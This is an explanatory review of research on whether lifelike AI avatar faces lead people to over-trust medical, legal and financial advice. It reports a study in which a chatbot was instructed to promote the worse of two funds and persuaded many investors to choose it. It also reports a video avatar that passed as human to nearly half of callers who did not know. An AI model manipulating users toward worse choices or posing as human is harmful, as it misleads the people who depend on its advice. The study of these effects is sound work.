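# Does a realistic human face make people over-trust an AI's professional advice?

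## What over-trust means, and what a face adds to AI advice

AI systems can now give medical, legal and financial advice through a lifelike talking face on a video call. Over-trust means trusting such an adviser more than its accuracy warrants. Researchers were studying misplaced reliance on automated systems in the 1990s, long before those systems had faces. A lifelike face adds the worry that people may accept a wrong answer they would have questioned in a chat window.

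Suppose a woman has had an ache in one calf since a long flight two days ago. On Friday evening, she video calls an AI and asks whether she can wait until Monday to see a doctor. The AI appears as a middle-aged man in a white coat, who holds her gaze and nods as she describes the pain. He tells her without hesitation that she has strained a muscle and can rest it over the weekend, so she waits. The advice is wrong because pain in one calf after a long flight can come from a blood clot, which can travel to the lungs. A doctor should see the leg the same day.

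The face may not have affected her decision, since she might also have waited after reading that sentence as text. To find out whether it did, a researcher has to distinguish several things that people often group together as "trusting AI."

### Trust, reliance and four outcomes

The woman's trust in the adviser is separate from her reliance on it. Trust is an attitude, the belief that she can depend on the adviser, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, such as following advice, rejecting it or checking it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on how people choose among AI advisers, makes much the same distinction, defining trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice.

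How much people trust a system often doesn't match how much they rely on it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that people also rely on a system to save time or effort. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, note that some people think little of a system but have to use it anyway. The woman could be in that position, because the clinic is shut until Monday. A questionnaire would then record her low opinion of the AI, but not that she followed its advice.

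Any single piece of advice is right or wrong, and the person follows it or rejects it, which makes four outcomes:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Good outcome | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Good outcome |

Calibrated reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the person can tell. It depends on discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Discrimination differs from how often someone follows advice overall. A person who accepts all advice, for example, never under-relies but shows no discrimination.

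People make both errors in practice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams played a question-answering game in which they could consult two AI systems. They missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct AI advice. When they started with the right answer, they gave it up for wrong advice 1.7% of the time, and that rate rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on the same wrong answer. Because the first rate was higher than the second overall, a design that only made the teams warier could easily have left them worse off.

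### Why more trust can be harmless

A hypothetical adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A wary user follows 60 of the answers without being able to tell which are right. That user follows 54 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and rejects 4 wrong ones by luck, making 58 right decisions in total. If a pleasant face persuades the same user to follow every answer, over-reliance rises from 6 wrong answers followed to 10, but right decisions also rise, from 58 to 90.

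A rise in over-reliance alone does not show that a face has done damage, because under-reliance may have fallen by more. But the same extra trust that helps users of a more accurate adviser hurts them when the adviser is right only 40 times in 100. In that case, moving from partial to full compliance cuts the user's right decisions from 48 to 40.

The errors also differ in how much harm they do. A needless trip to the doctor wastes an evening, but a missed clot can kill, so counting each as one mistake hides the difference. A face could increase the number of right decisions and still do net harm if it also caused a few more of the serious errors.

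Raees and Papangelis take a stricter view. They do not count following an accurate system every time as appropriate reliance, because the user is merely complying. They seem right that this shows no skill, but too harsh on the user. Someone who cannot tell good medical advice from bad does best by following an adviser that is nearly always right. The habit becomes a problem later, if the user asks a question that the system handles badly or turns to a worse system with an equally realistic face.

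### Why professional advice is a hard case

Ibrahim and colleagues list medicine among the fields where over-reliance is comparatively easy to assess, because researchers can check the advice against verifiable outcomes. They contrast it with life choices and ethical judgments, which have no benchmark for a correct answer. But the woman with the sore calf can't check the advice as a researcher can, because she would need the very knowledge she was asking for.

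Often she cannot check the advice afterwards either. A bad medical answer may do no visible harm because the complaint clears up by itself. A badly drafted will can look fine until the person who made it dies. Financial advice can make or lose money in a given year because of the market, whether or not the advice was sound. People learn how far to trust a weather forecast by seeing the next day's weather, but much professional advice gives them no such feedback.

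Professional training gives only limited protection against over-trust. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who filed a court brief containing six case citations that a language model had made up. The lawyers did not look up the cases, though they knew how to. A client reading the brief would probably not have known how to check them.

This matters for measurement too. *AI, Take the Wheel* counts over-reliance only among players whose own first answer was right, which works for a quiz. Many people come to a doctor or a lawyer with no first answer to abandon, so an experiment on professional advice may have to define the error more simply, as following advice that is wrong. (How to turn either definition into a score is a matter for the design of experiments.)

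### What a talking avatar bundles together

An anthropomorphic cue is any feature that makes a system seem human. The man in the white coat has a face and a voice, looks at the caller, and nods and pauses at the right moments. He wears a doctor's clothes, and the caption may give him a doctor's title. Together, these cues can produce social presence, the feeling of being with another person. Theories disagree about whether that should raise or lower trust.

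None of these features makes the answer more likely to be right. *Griffin*, an October 2026 announcement of a new live avatar by the company Tavus, describes how most real-time AI works. One program transcribes the user's speech, a language model replies to the transcript, and further programs turn the reply into a voice and a face. In such a system, the language model produces the medical content before any software draws the doctor. The avatar's white coat is a design choice, so it isn't evidence of medical training the way a coat on a person in a hospital usually is.

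Studies of "AI with a face" have used very different things. The simplest is a still photo beside a block of text. A stylised avatar is a cartoon-like or visibly artificial character, which may move and speak. A photorealistic avatar looks like a real person on video, and can be either recorded or live. Recorded video lets a researcher show every participant the same words with the same expression, but it cannot react to anyone. A live avatar can answer, interrupt and nod, which makes it much closer to the products on sale, but no two participants have quite the same conversation.

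### Four comparisons

An experiment on faces needs something to compare the face with, and the choice decides what the result can mean.

| Comparison | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar against real human | Do people treat the avatar's advice as they would a person's? | Whether the face adds anything to the words |
| Realistic against stylised avatar | Does lifelikeness itself matter? | Whether any face is better or worse than none |
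| Avatar against text or voice | Does the whole package change what people do? | Which part of the package did it |
| Human-like picture against no picture | Does the mere sight of a face matter? | What a moving, responsive face would do |

Comparing an avatar with a text chatbot is closest to a company's real decision about whether to add a face to its chatbot, but the results are also the easiest to over-interpret. In *Talking Surveys* (Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric, 2026), 80 people in the UK took a survey with follow-up questions, asked by either a live photorealistic avatar or a text chatbot. People gave the avatar longer and more informative replies. Satisfaction did not differ significantly, and some participants complained of delays or an uncanny-valley reaction, the proposed drop in liking when an artificial figure looks almost human.

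We can't tell whether the face caused the longer replies, because the avatar group also heard a voice, spoke their answers, and chose their interviewer from six appearances. The chatbot group typed their answers and had no choice of interviewer. Speaking is quicker than typing, and that alone might account for a good part of the difference. Combining these features was fine for Krajcovic and colleagues' purpose, which was to test a survey tool. Isolating the effect of the face would require a comparison with the same voice and no picture.

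Whichever of the four comparisons a study makes, it can measure over-reliance only if some of the advice is wrong. If all the advice is right, a face that gets people to follow more of it improves their decisions, and the study can't show how the face would affect their response to wrong advice.

### How lifelike live avatars had become by late 2026

On October 1, 2026, Tavus announced that 48% of the people who had a one-minute video call with Griffin believed they had talked to a real human. Its earlier systems had reached 2% at most. The company said this was the first time a system had passed a real-time video Turing test. The test is named after Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine by whether it can seem human in conversation.

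Antipov (2026), in *ИИ научился притворяться человеком настолько хорошо, что за минуту обманул почти каждого*, a report for a Russian security news site, describes a study in which Tavus recruited participants from the US and Europe through an independent research platform. Tavus told them they would talk with another participant for a minute about their plans for the year. Their partner was actually Griffin-Lite, a research version of the model, which generated the face, the voice and the replies. Afterwards they summarised what their partner had said and rated how natural the call was and how much they trusted the partner. The survey asked only at the end whether the partner might have been an AI. Of the 54 participants, 26 had taken it for a human, compared with 1 of 41 in a similar test of Tavus's previous system.

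With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 61%. Even the low end is far above 1 in 41, so the difference between the two systems looks real. It is much less clear how close Griffin comes to a human, because Antipov reports no figure for calls between two real people. That figure would be below 100%, because people sometimes mistake real humans for AI. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, participants in five-minute text chats judged actual humans to be human only 67% of the time, against 54% for the language model GPT-4.

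The set-up also favoured the avatar, because participants expected a person and more than half of them never considered anything else during the call. Callers would be harder to fool if they set out to expose the avatar or had ten minutes instead of one. Text models have already passed as human in conversations of five or 15 minutes, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. For video, Alvy (2026), in *Griffin, la IA que vuelve a poner el test de Turing*, grants that the demonstration is convincing but asks for the full calls and a neutral team to assess them.

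The people whom Griffin fooled were almost as confident in their judgment as those who spotted the AI, which bears directly on over-trust. Antipov reports average confidence of 79% and 81%, respectively.

Much of the gain seems to come from timing. A conventional voice system waits for the caller to finish before working out a reply. Griffin-Lite takes in sound and picture continuously while it generates video in pieces of about a third of a second, so it can nod in the middle of the caller's sentence or stop when the caller interrupts. The face reacts to a sound after 0.43 seconds on average. On VideoFDB, an independent test that the chipmaker Nvidia built from 237 clips of real video calls, the model scored 3.83 out of 5 for its own reactions, compared with 3.92 for humans. It did less well at picking up the other person's signals, scoring 3.73 compared with 4.20 for humans.

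Mistaking an avatar for a human is a different error from over-trusting its advice. Griffin's callers chatted about their plans and had no advice to follow or reject. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in Nautilus' *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (2026), objects to the deception itself and cannot think of any legitimate situation in which an avatar should be indistinguishable from a person. Antipov reports that Tavus plans to add clear signs that the speaker is an AI before a wider release. Even if those signs fully met Seth's objection, the woman with the sore calf might still wait until Monday, despite knowing that she was talking to a machine.

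The research on faces also predates the faces now arriving. Krajcovic and colleagues published in June 2026, but they chose their avatar software in November 2024, almost two years before Griffin. Some of the delays and oddities that put their participants off may already be disappearing, and people who dislike a slightly wrong face may not dislike one that looks right.

### Who is using them

Some professionals have begun to let such systems use their faces. Harvard Business School uses chat and video avatars of its professors in Foundry, an online boot camp for founders that it launched in April 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), students practise pitching to the video avatars, which ask follow-up questions and give advice. The executive coach Alisa Cohn refers prospective clients who cannot afford her fee to her AI double. Many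 doubles have no face, though. The podcast host Lenny Rachitsky has one that works by voice and text and has about 100 conversations a day.

AI advisers with faces are also appearing in medicine. Patients in China already get health consultations through AI doubles of doctors, according to *医生有了AI分身，看病会不一样吗* (2026) on the People's Daily website, 人民网. *Replik Care* (Teston, 2026) describes a French start-up whose AI avatars pass on the knowledge of health professionals. Tavus lists healthcare agents among the uses for its video products. Google has tested AMIE, its research medical AI, in real-time video consultations, so far in simulated settings, according to *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026). General-purpose assistants such as Muse are also getting faces, according to Tom's Guide's *Chatbots and agents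 like Muse are getting a face*.

Some people do not accept an AI double in place of the real person. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School and has limited office hours, offered them meetings with his AI double, but it did not go well. "They actually want to meet me," he told The Straits Times.

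## Why a face might raise trust, and why it might lower it

Nearly half of Griffin's callers thought it was a person, while Lou Shipley's students insisted on Shipley himself. Psychologists have theories that could explain either reaction. Most concern how people see an adviser and have little to do with how they examine the advice. If a face only makes the adviser more convincing, people should follow more of its advice, whether right or wrong. It would be worse if the face also made them less able to tell right advice from wrong.

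### Treating a computer as a person

According to the "computers are social actors" theory, people treat computers socially out of habit. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules and expectations to computers, including gender stereotypes. They called this behavior mindless because people do it without considering whether a machine warrants it.

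On this argument, an avatar's face and voice prompt people to treat it with the manners they use with each other, and those manners lead them to defer to it. Many patients find it awkward to contradict a doctor or ask how he knows. If the woman with the sore calf feels the same awkwardness on her video call, she will accept more of what she hears, right or wrong. That makes wrong advice more dangerous, because a blunt question might have exposed the mistake. But her politeness may not affect what she does after the call. She could thank the avatar and still go to hospital.

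In the best-known experiment, from 1994, participants used a computer tutor that praised its own performance, then rated it on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer gave higher ratings, 5.6 against 4.5, as though sparing its feelings. Each group had only ten people. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found an average rating of 5.7 in both groups.

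Heyselaar's explanation is that people treat a technology socially while it is new and stop once they are used to it. Heyselaar concedes that participants may instead have been polite on both computers because people now assume all computers share data. The tutor was also designed without a face or voice, so the result is little evidence of how people would treat an avatar that nods. The result does count against the original claim that the social response is automatic and doesn't wear off. If novelty matters, experiments on the first lifelike avatars may not predict how people will treat such avatars in ten years.

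### From presence to credibility

Social presence theory gives a different explanation, in which a face makes callers feel they have company, and that warm feeling improves their opinion of the adviser. According to source credibility theory, people then decide whether to believe the message based on how expert and trustworthy the adviser seems. Neither step depends on whether the message is true, so we would again expect callers to follow both right and wrong advice more often.

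Huo, Li and Lin (2026), in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, tested the two theories together. They showed 536 people in China a video about sleep and health, labelled as AI-generated. Half saw a photorealistic presenter who greeted them and gestured, and half saw a stylised figure who mostly stood still. The realistic version produced more social presence. People who felt more presence rated the presenter as more credible, and those who gave higher credibility ratings trusted the information more. Once the analysis controlled for presence and credibility, the realistic version had no significant further effect on trust.

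That pattern fits the theory, but only the first link is based on random assignment. Viewers answered all the questions in one sitting, so those who already believed the sleep advice may have rated the presenter more highly as a result. The realistic presenter's video was also about 28 seconds longer.

Presence may also depend on whether people believe they are with a human or an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert (2026) found that the AI's advantage appeared only when it was labelled as human. An avatar identified as an AI might therefore benefit less from its face than Griffin did.

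### Warmth, competence and the look of a face

A client needs an adviser who means well and knows the subject. According to Fiske, Cuddy and Glick's *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, people judge these two qualities separately. Warmth covers traits related to intentions, such as friendliness, sincerity and trustworthiness, and competence covers ability. People judge warmth first and usually give it more weight.

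So when people call a face "trustworthy", they are judging the person's intentions. The man in the white coat can look sincere and still be wrong about a blood clot. On this theory, a kind face should make people like him, while signs of ability, like the coat, should do more to make them follow his advice. The two judgments are not fully separate, because people who think someone is warm are also somewhat more likely to think that person is able.

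According to Fiske and colleagues, one malicious act can ruin a person's reputation for warmth, but a few blunders do little harm to a reputation for competence, as with the absent-minded professor. A client might therefore keep relying on an avatar that has seemed knowledgeable, even after it gives a plainly wrong answer.

In text chat, competence seems to raise trust more than warmth does. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to show different levels of warmth and competence to 58 participants. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. Warmth also made the chatbot seem more human, by 1.3 points, but competence made no significant difference to how human it seemed. Making an AI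 seem more human is therefore different from making people trust it. Some of the trust was presumably deserved, though, since a chatbot instructed to be incompetent gives worse answers.

People also quickly judge character from facial features. In *First impressions* (2006), judgements of trustworthiness and competence made after seeing a face for a tenth of a second closely matched those other people made without a time limit. *Preferential looking studies of trustworthiness detection confound structural and expressive cues* describes such impressions as having little or no basis in reality, although they influence financial and legal decisions.

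Faces also affect whether people believe plain statements. Marini, Paglieri and colleagues (2022), in *Facial impression of trustworthiness biases statement credibility unless suppressed by facemask*, gave Italian volunteers ten seconds to judge claims, for example that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun. People judged 56% of the claims true beside a trustworthy-looking face and 46% beside an untrustworthy-looking one. Surgical masks over the faces removed the difference. Half the claims were false, so if the faces shifted belief in true and false claims equally, they didn't change overall accuracy, because people accepted as many extra false claims as extra true ones.

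When money is at stake, how much a trustworthy-looking face raises trust depends on what else people know. In *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* (Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues, 2012), participants invested in partners who could keep the money or share the proceeds. When participants saw only a computer-generated face, they invested 42% more in trustworthy-looking partners than in untrustworthy-looking ones. When they also saw each partner's past behavior, the gap shrank to 6%. Compared with showing past behavior alone, adding a trustworthy face raised the average investment by about 1.6 units out of 100, and adding an untrustworthy face lowered it by about 1.8.

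Those numbers suggest that a face's effect on trust depends on the face. Rezlescu and colleagues chose bone structure and features because a person can't fake them, but a company designing an avatar can set them however it likes and is unlikely to choose the untrustworthy version. Its clients will seldom have a track record to consult, so their situation is closer to the 42% condition than the 6% one. The comparison is limited because people in an investment game judge whether a partner seems honest, and medical advice can be honest and wrong.

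### Why a face might backfire

The uncanny valley is the most familiar reason to expect a realistic face to lower trust. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that affinity for artificial figures rises as they become more human-like, then gives way to unease. Mori wrote about affinity, not trust, so experiments must test whether trust falls too. If unease does make people trust an adviser less, they will follow less of its advice, good and bad. A slightly wrong face would then give some accidental protection against bad advice, and better graphics would remove that protection.

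Persuasion knowledge is a slower and more deliberate kind of resistance. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued in 1994 that people learn over a lifetime how advertisers and salespeople work, and reinterpret a tactic once they recognise it. Suppose a bank's avatar nods sympathetically while recommending one of the bank's own funds. A client who reflects that someone at the bank chose the nod may discount the recommendation, even if the fund suits her. She would then reject more advice, both right and wrong. If her suspicion instead leads her to look up the fund's fees, she may get better at telling right advice from wrong. Both responses depend on her recognising the face as a tactic, which is easy to miss because every human adviser has a face.

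Some people also think of machines as more objective than humans, a rule of thumb that the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls the machine heuristic. Someone who consults an AI about tax may want an adviser with no moods and no commission to earn, and a human face could make the AI seem less objective. On this account, the face makes people less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether right or wrong, and the effect is probably largest on questions with a factual answer. It should disappear for callers who think the avatar is human, because they never assumed it had a machine's objectivity.

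### Whether clients can weigh the advice

All of these theories treat the client as reacting to the adviser, but people sometimes respond to the argument. According to the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, people who are both motivated and able to think a message through respond mainly to its content. People who lack the motivation or the ability rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise.

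In an experiment published in 1981, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman had students listen to a case for a new compulsory exam. Students who believed the exam could start the next year responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who believed it was ten years off responded mainly to the expertise of the source.

Under the model, a face could still matter to people asking about their health, legal trouble or savings, even though they care a great deal about the answer. Those students could tell a good argument about exams from a bad one, but the woman with the sore calf can't weigh the diagnosis, however motivated she is, so she has to go by how the doctor comes across.

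The model therefore doesn't settle the matter for lay clients, but it does predict that a face should matter most on questions they can't evaluate. A tenant might easily spot that an AI has misread the date on a lease but have no idea whether it has misread the law. The format may also reduce her ability to judge. She can reread a paragraph of text, but she has to keep up with a talking avatar, which leaves her less time to notice that something doesn't follow. In that case the face would make people worse at telling good advice from bad, as well as leading them to follow more advice overall.

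### Does seeing a mind in the AI drive reliance?

A common worry is that a face makes people see a mind in the AI, and that seeing a mind makes them rely on it. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) distinguish two aspects of mind, agency (including planning and communicating) and experience (including pain and pleasure). They also argue that fluent language is enough to give the impression of a mind. A text chatbot may therefore already give much of the impression that a face could add.

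Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans what mental capacities they thought ChatGPT had. The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time. When it contradicted them, they switched 58% of the time. Their accuracy was 62.7% before the advice and 63.1% after it, so the switches to wrong answers roughly cancelled the switches to right ones.

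People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took more of its advice, while those who credited it with more feelings took slightly less. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that an emotional AI may seem volatile or biased on factual questions, though they allow that feelings might matter more in advice about relationships or mental health. People who believed more strongly that ChatGPT was conscious reported higher trust on the questionnaire but did not take more advice, so the questionnaire alone would have seemed to confirm the worry about over-trust.

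These are correlations, so testing for a causal effect requires an experiment that changes what people believe. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 604 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Participants then answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The companion video led people to see more of a mind in language models, but it did not significantly change how often they agreed with Theta (76.6% of the time, against 75.8% for people who saw no video).

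This null result is evidence against a large effect, but the test was too weak to rule out a small one. Chen and colleagues also found that people who credited language models with more ability to think agreed with Theta more often, while crediting them with emotions made no significant difference. In their earlier experiment with 470 people, the companion video raised perceived thinking ability by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Based on their correlation, an increase of that size should raise agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points, and groups of 150 people are far too small to detect that.

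The machine video made people warier of answers in which Theta contradicted itself. Since those answers were right as often as wrong, the wariness did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier experiment, people who watched the tool video reported more trust in language models' output than people who watched the companion video, which fits the belief that machines are objective. But framing does not always change what people believe. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) varied whether news stories described language models in human or computational terms, and the 529 participants attributed the same mental capacities to the models either way.

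None of these studies of mind attribution showed participants a face. If their findings apply to faces, the kind of mind a face suggests will matter more than how much of a mind it suggests. A white coat and an assured manner suggest knowledge, and both Colombatto and Chen found that attributing knowledge was associated with taking more advice. A concerned look suggests feelings, and neither study found that association for feelings.

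### What each theory predicts

The predictions below are for a client who cannot easily check the advice.

| Theory | Following of right advice | Following of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Computers are social actors | Up | Up, with fewer questions that might expose the error |
| Social presence and source credibility | Up | Up |
| Warmth and competence | Up if the face suggests ability, less so if it only suggests kindness | Same, and confidence survives a few mistakes |
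| Rapid judgements from faces | Up or down, depending on the face | Up or down, depending on the face |
| Uncanny valley | Down if the face looks slightly wrong | Down if the face looks slightly wrong |
| Persuasion knowledge | Down if the client notices the tactic, unless she checks | Down if the client notices the tactic |
| Machines as more objective | Down | Down |
| Elaboration likelihood | Up if the face suggests expertise | Up if the face suggests expertise; little change for a client able to weigh the content |

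## How far people follow medical, legal and financial AI advice without a face

How much a face can increase people's willingness to follow AI advice depends on how readily they already follow the same advice as text. In finance, they follow it so readily that a chatbot can persuade many of them to choose the worse of two funds. In the main medical trial, people often ignored correct suggestions. There is too little evidence on legal advice to set a baseline.

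### Finance: a chatbot that could push either way

The clearest evidence comes from *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), in which people chose between two virtual index funds. One fund was certain to leave them worse off, but working out which one took some arithmetic.

Participants first chose how much of a 100-unit income to invest in each of six periods, and only then saw the fees. One fund took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value. The other took 6 units and 3%. Ignoring growth, which multiplies both equally, someone who paid in 30 units would keep 25.5 in the first fund (28 × 0.91) and 23.3 in the second (24 × 0.97). Someone who paid in 100 would keep 89.2 in the first and 91.2 in the second. The second fund is better for payments above about 67 units. Both funds tracked the same index, so market luck and attitudes to risk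 could not change which was better, and the task had a clearer right answer than most real financial choices.

Some participants chose alone. Others first exchanged messages with a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers told it to promote one of the two funds, picked at random, but gave it no arguments to use. When they asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, so its bad advice came from its instructions. In other groups the adviser was a human typing in a chat window, who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the promoted fund.

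Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. After advice, the share depended heavily on which fund the adviser was promoting:

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human, no financial background required | 80.1% | 48.8% |
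| Human, working as a financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

About 66% of people ended up in the worse fund when the neutral chatbot promoted it, compared with 36% of people who got no advice. The over-reliance rate is the full 66%, but only the difference, almost 30 points, can be attributed to the chatbot.

People resisted bad advice a little more than good advice. On balance, good advice led about 65% of those who would otherwise have chosen wrongly to choose well, while bad advice misled about 46% of those who would otherwise have chosen well. Perhaps people who had worked out the fees were harder to persuade, or the chatbot had better arguments when it was right.

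The chatbot moved people further than the lay advisers did in both directions. Professional advisers came closer to matching it. When they promoted the worse fund, they did almost as much harm as the chatbot, and the difference could be due to chance because only 200 investors had a professional adviser. All the human advisers typed their advice, so they lacked any advantage they might have had in person.

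Greubel and colleagues examined the transcripts to find out why the chatbot had an advantage over the humans. The chatbot mentioned fees in 91% of conversations, against 81% for the humans, but the kinds of argument used explained almost none of its advantage. A persuasiveness score explained much more, with the chatbot averaging 6.2 out of 9 and the humans 4.7. However, GPT-5 mini both wrote the chatbot's advice and gave those scores, so they may be biased toward its own style.

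Telling people about a conflict of interest made no detectable difference. In the bank version, participants knew that their bank supplied the chatbot and that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus depending on which fund they chose. They followed its advice as closely as the neutral chatbot's, although people who understand sales tactics should have discounted it. One possible reason is that the researchers did not say which fund earned the bonus, so a suspicious investor could not tell which way to correct. This can't be the full explanation, though. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and others in which chatbots steered shoppers to sponsored products, and openly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

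At the index's average growth, picking the worse fund cost investors at most 9 pence each, so they had little reason to spend ten minutes on the arithmetic. Someone investing a pension might take more care, or might rely on the adviser more out of worry.

### What the wording does by itself

Text can also sound more or less professional. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 US adults written advice on eight money decisions, such as paying off a credit card or holding too much of one stock. Each recommendation was written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum member, with the same facts and conclusion in all three versions. When participants compared all three, 47% ranked the planner's style first, 29% the forum member's and 24% the AI's.

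Labelling advice as coming from an expert raised people's stated willingness to follow it by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with unlabelled advice, whatever its style. Yet only 7% of participants said the source had influenced their ranking.

A language model can write like a financial planner when asked, so text alone can convey some of the authority that a suit or a white coat would give an avatar. A company whose chatbot already writes like a professional may therefore gain less from adding a face than one whose chatbot doesn't. Kapadia and colleagues used only sound advice, so they could not test whether the planner's style would also have persuaded people to follow bad advice.

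### Medicine: willing to follow, slow to do it

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3, an early language model, 150 questions from a website where doctors answer the public. Four physicians graded the AI's answers and placed 44% of them in a "low accuracy" group. About 100 lay people then rated a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them.

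Participants rated how likely they would be to follow the advice on a five-point scale. The doctors' answers scored 3.68, the accurate AI answers 4.00 and the less accurate AI answers 3.85, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Participants considered 87% of the less accurate AI answers valid, compared with 81% of the doctors' answers.

Some of the "low accuracy" answers were merely doubtful, because an answer fell into that group if most of the graders marked it "maybe" or worse. The graders also knew that they were marking an AI. When six other physicians marked AI and doctors' answers without knowing which was which, they found no significant difference in accuracy. However, the doctors' answers were a low standard for comparison. Hedrih (2025) points out in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* that the doctors were contributing to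 a forum voluntarily and may not have been trying to give their best answers.

The main comparison with doctors is therefore shaky. There is better support for the narrower finding that people's willingness to follow an AI answer barely changed with the grade physicians gave it. But these people were imagining someone else's illness and read a single reply, with no chance to ask questions, and nobody observed what they did afterwards.

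In February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues reported a trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each of the 1,298 UK adults in the trial worked through one or two medical scenarios as if they were ill at home. They listed the conditions they were considering and chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups could each converse with a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search and their own knowledge.

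When the models were given the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 95% of the time and picked the right action 56% of the time. People using those models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and picked the right action less than 45% of the time. People without a model named a relevant condition more often than those using one, and picked the right action about as often.

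Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out details the model needed. The model still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations. Since people listed one in only about a third of their answers, they must have left out a correct suggestion around half the time they saw one.

Participants chose among the AI's suggestions hardly better than chance, so excessive wariness alone doesn't explain their apparent under-reliance. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of those suggestions were right, compared with 39% of the conditions that participants finally listed.

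If a face had persuaded these people to accept more of the model's suggestions, they would have added about two wrong conditions for every right one. It would not have helped when the model lacked the facts. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Trusting the model more would have helped the first user but might have killed the second.

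All three models are now out of date. Newer ones may be better at drawing out the missing details, but their advice on how urgently to seek care can still be unsafe. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems tell patients where to seek care, cites a study of ChatGPT Health in which the consumer tool recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home. The woman with the sore calf could plausibly have received the same bad advice from a text-only chatbot.

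*SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people in the US to one of five symptom-checking AIs in the Fitbit app. The researchers mainly wanted to measure whether the AI's list of possible diagnoses was accurate. A trial can do that well without recording whether anyone went to a doctor, so a large sample alone doesn't show how far people follow the advice.

### Law: one old experiment and some ratings

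In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) gave 71 people wrong advice from an expert system, a program that applies rules supplied by specialists, and 36 of them agreed with it every time. Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023) report in *Whom Do We Trust?* that the cases were legal and the overall rate of agreement was 79%, even though participants also had a correct analysis from a lawyer. The 79% is presumably a share of all judgements, since only about half the people agreed every time.

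Dijkstra explained this with the elaboration likelihood model, with the expert system itself as the cue. People who always agreed with the system reported less mental effort, remembered less of the material and found the cases easier than the others did. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had just trusted it. They may instead have seen no need to study the cases because they thought them easy. Either way, many people did not use the correct answer even though it was available.

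The system may have been persuasive partly because it was a machine. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga found that 84 people considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same argument. Amiot and colleagues found a similar preference in behaviour, using questions about surviving in the wilderness. Their 48 participants followed a chatbot's advice 64% of the time and a human's 31% of the time, although an experimenter secretly wrote the messages for both. The "human" had a smiling portrait and the "chatbot" had a logo. Participants followed the human less often despite the portrait, but the advisers' names, typing speed and phrasing also differed, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a face alone.

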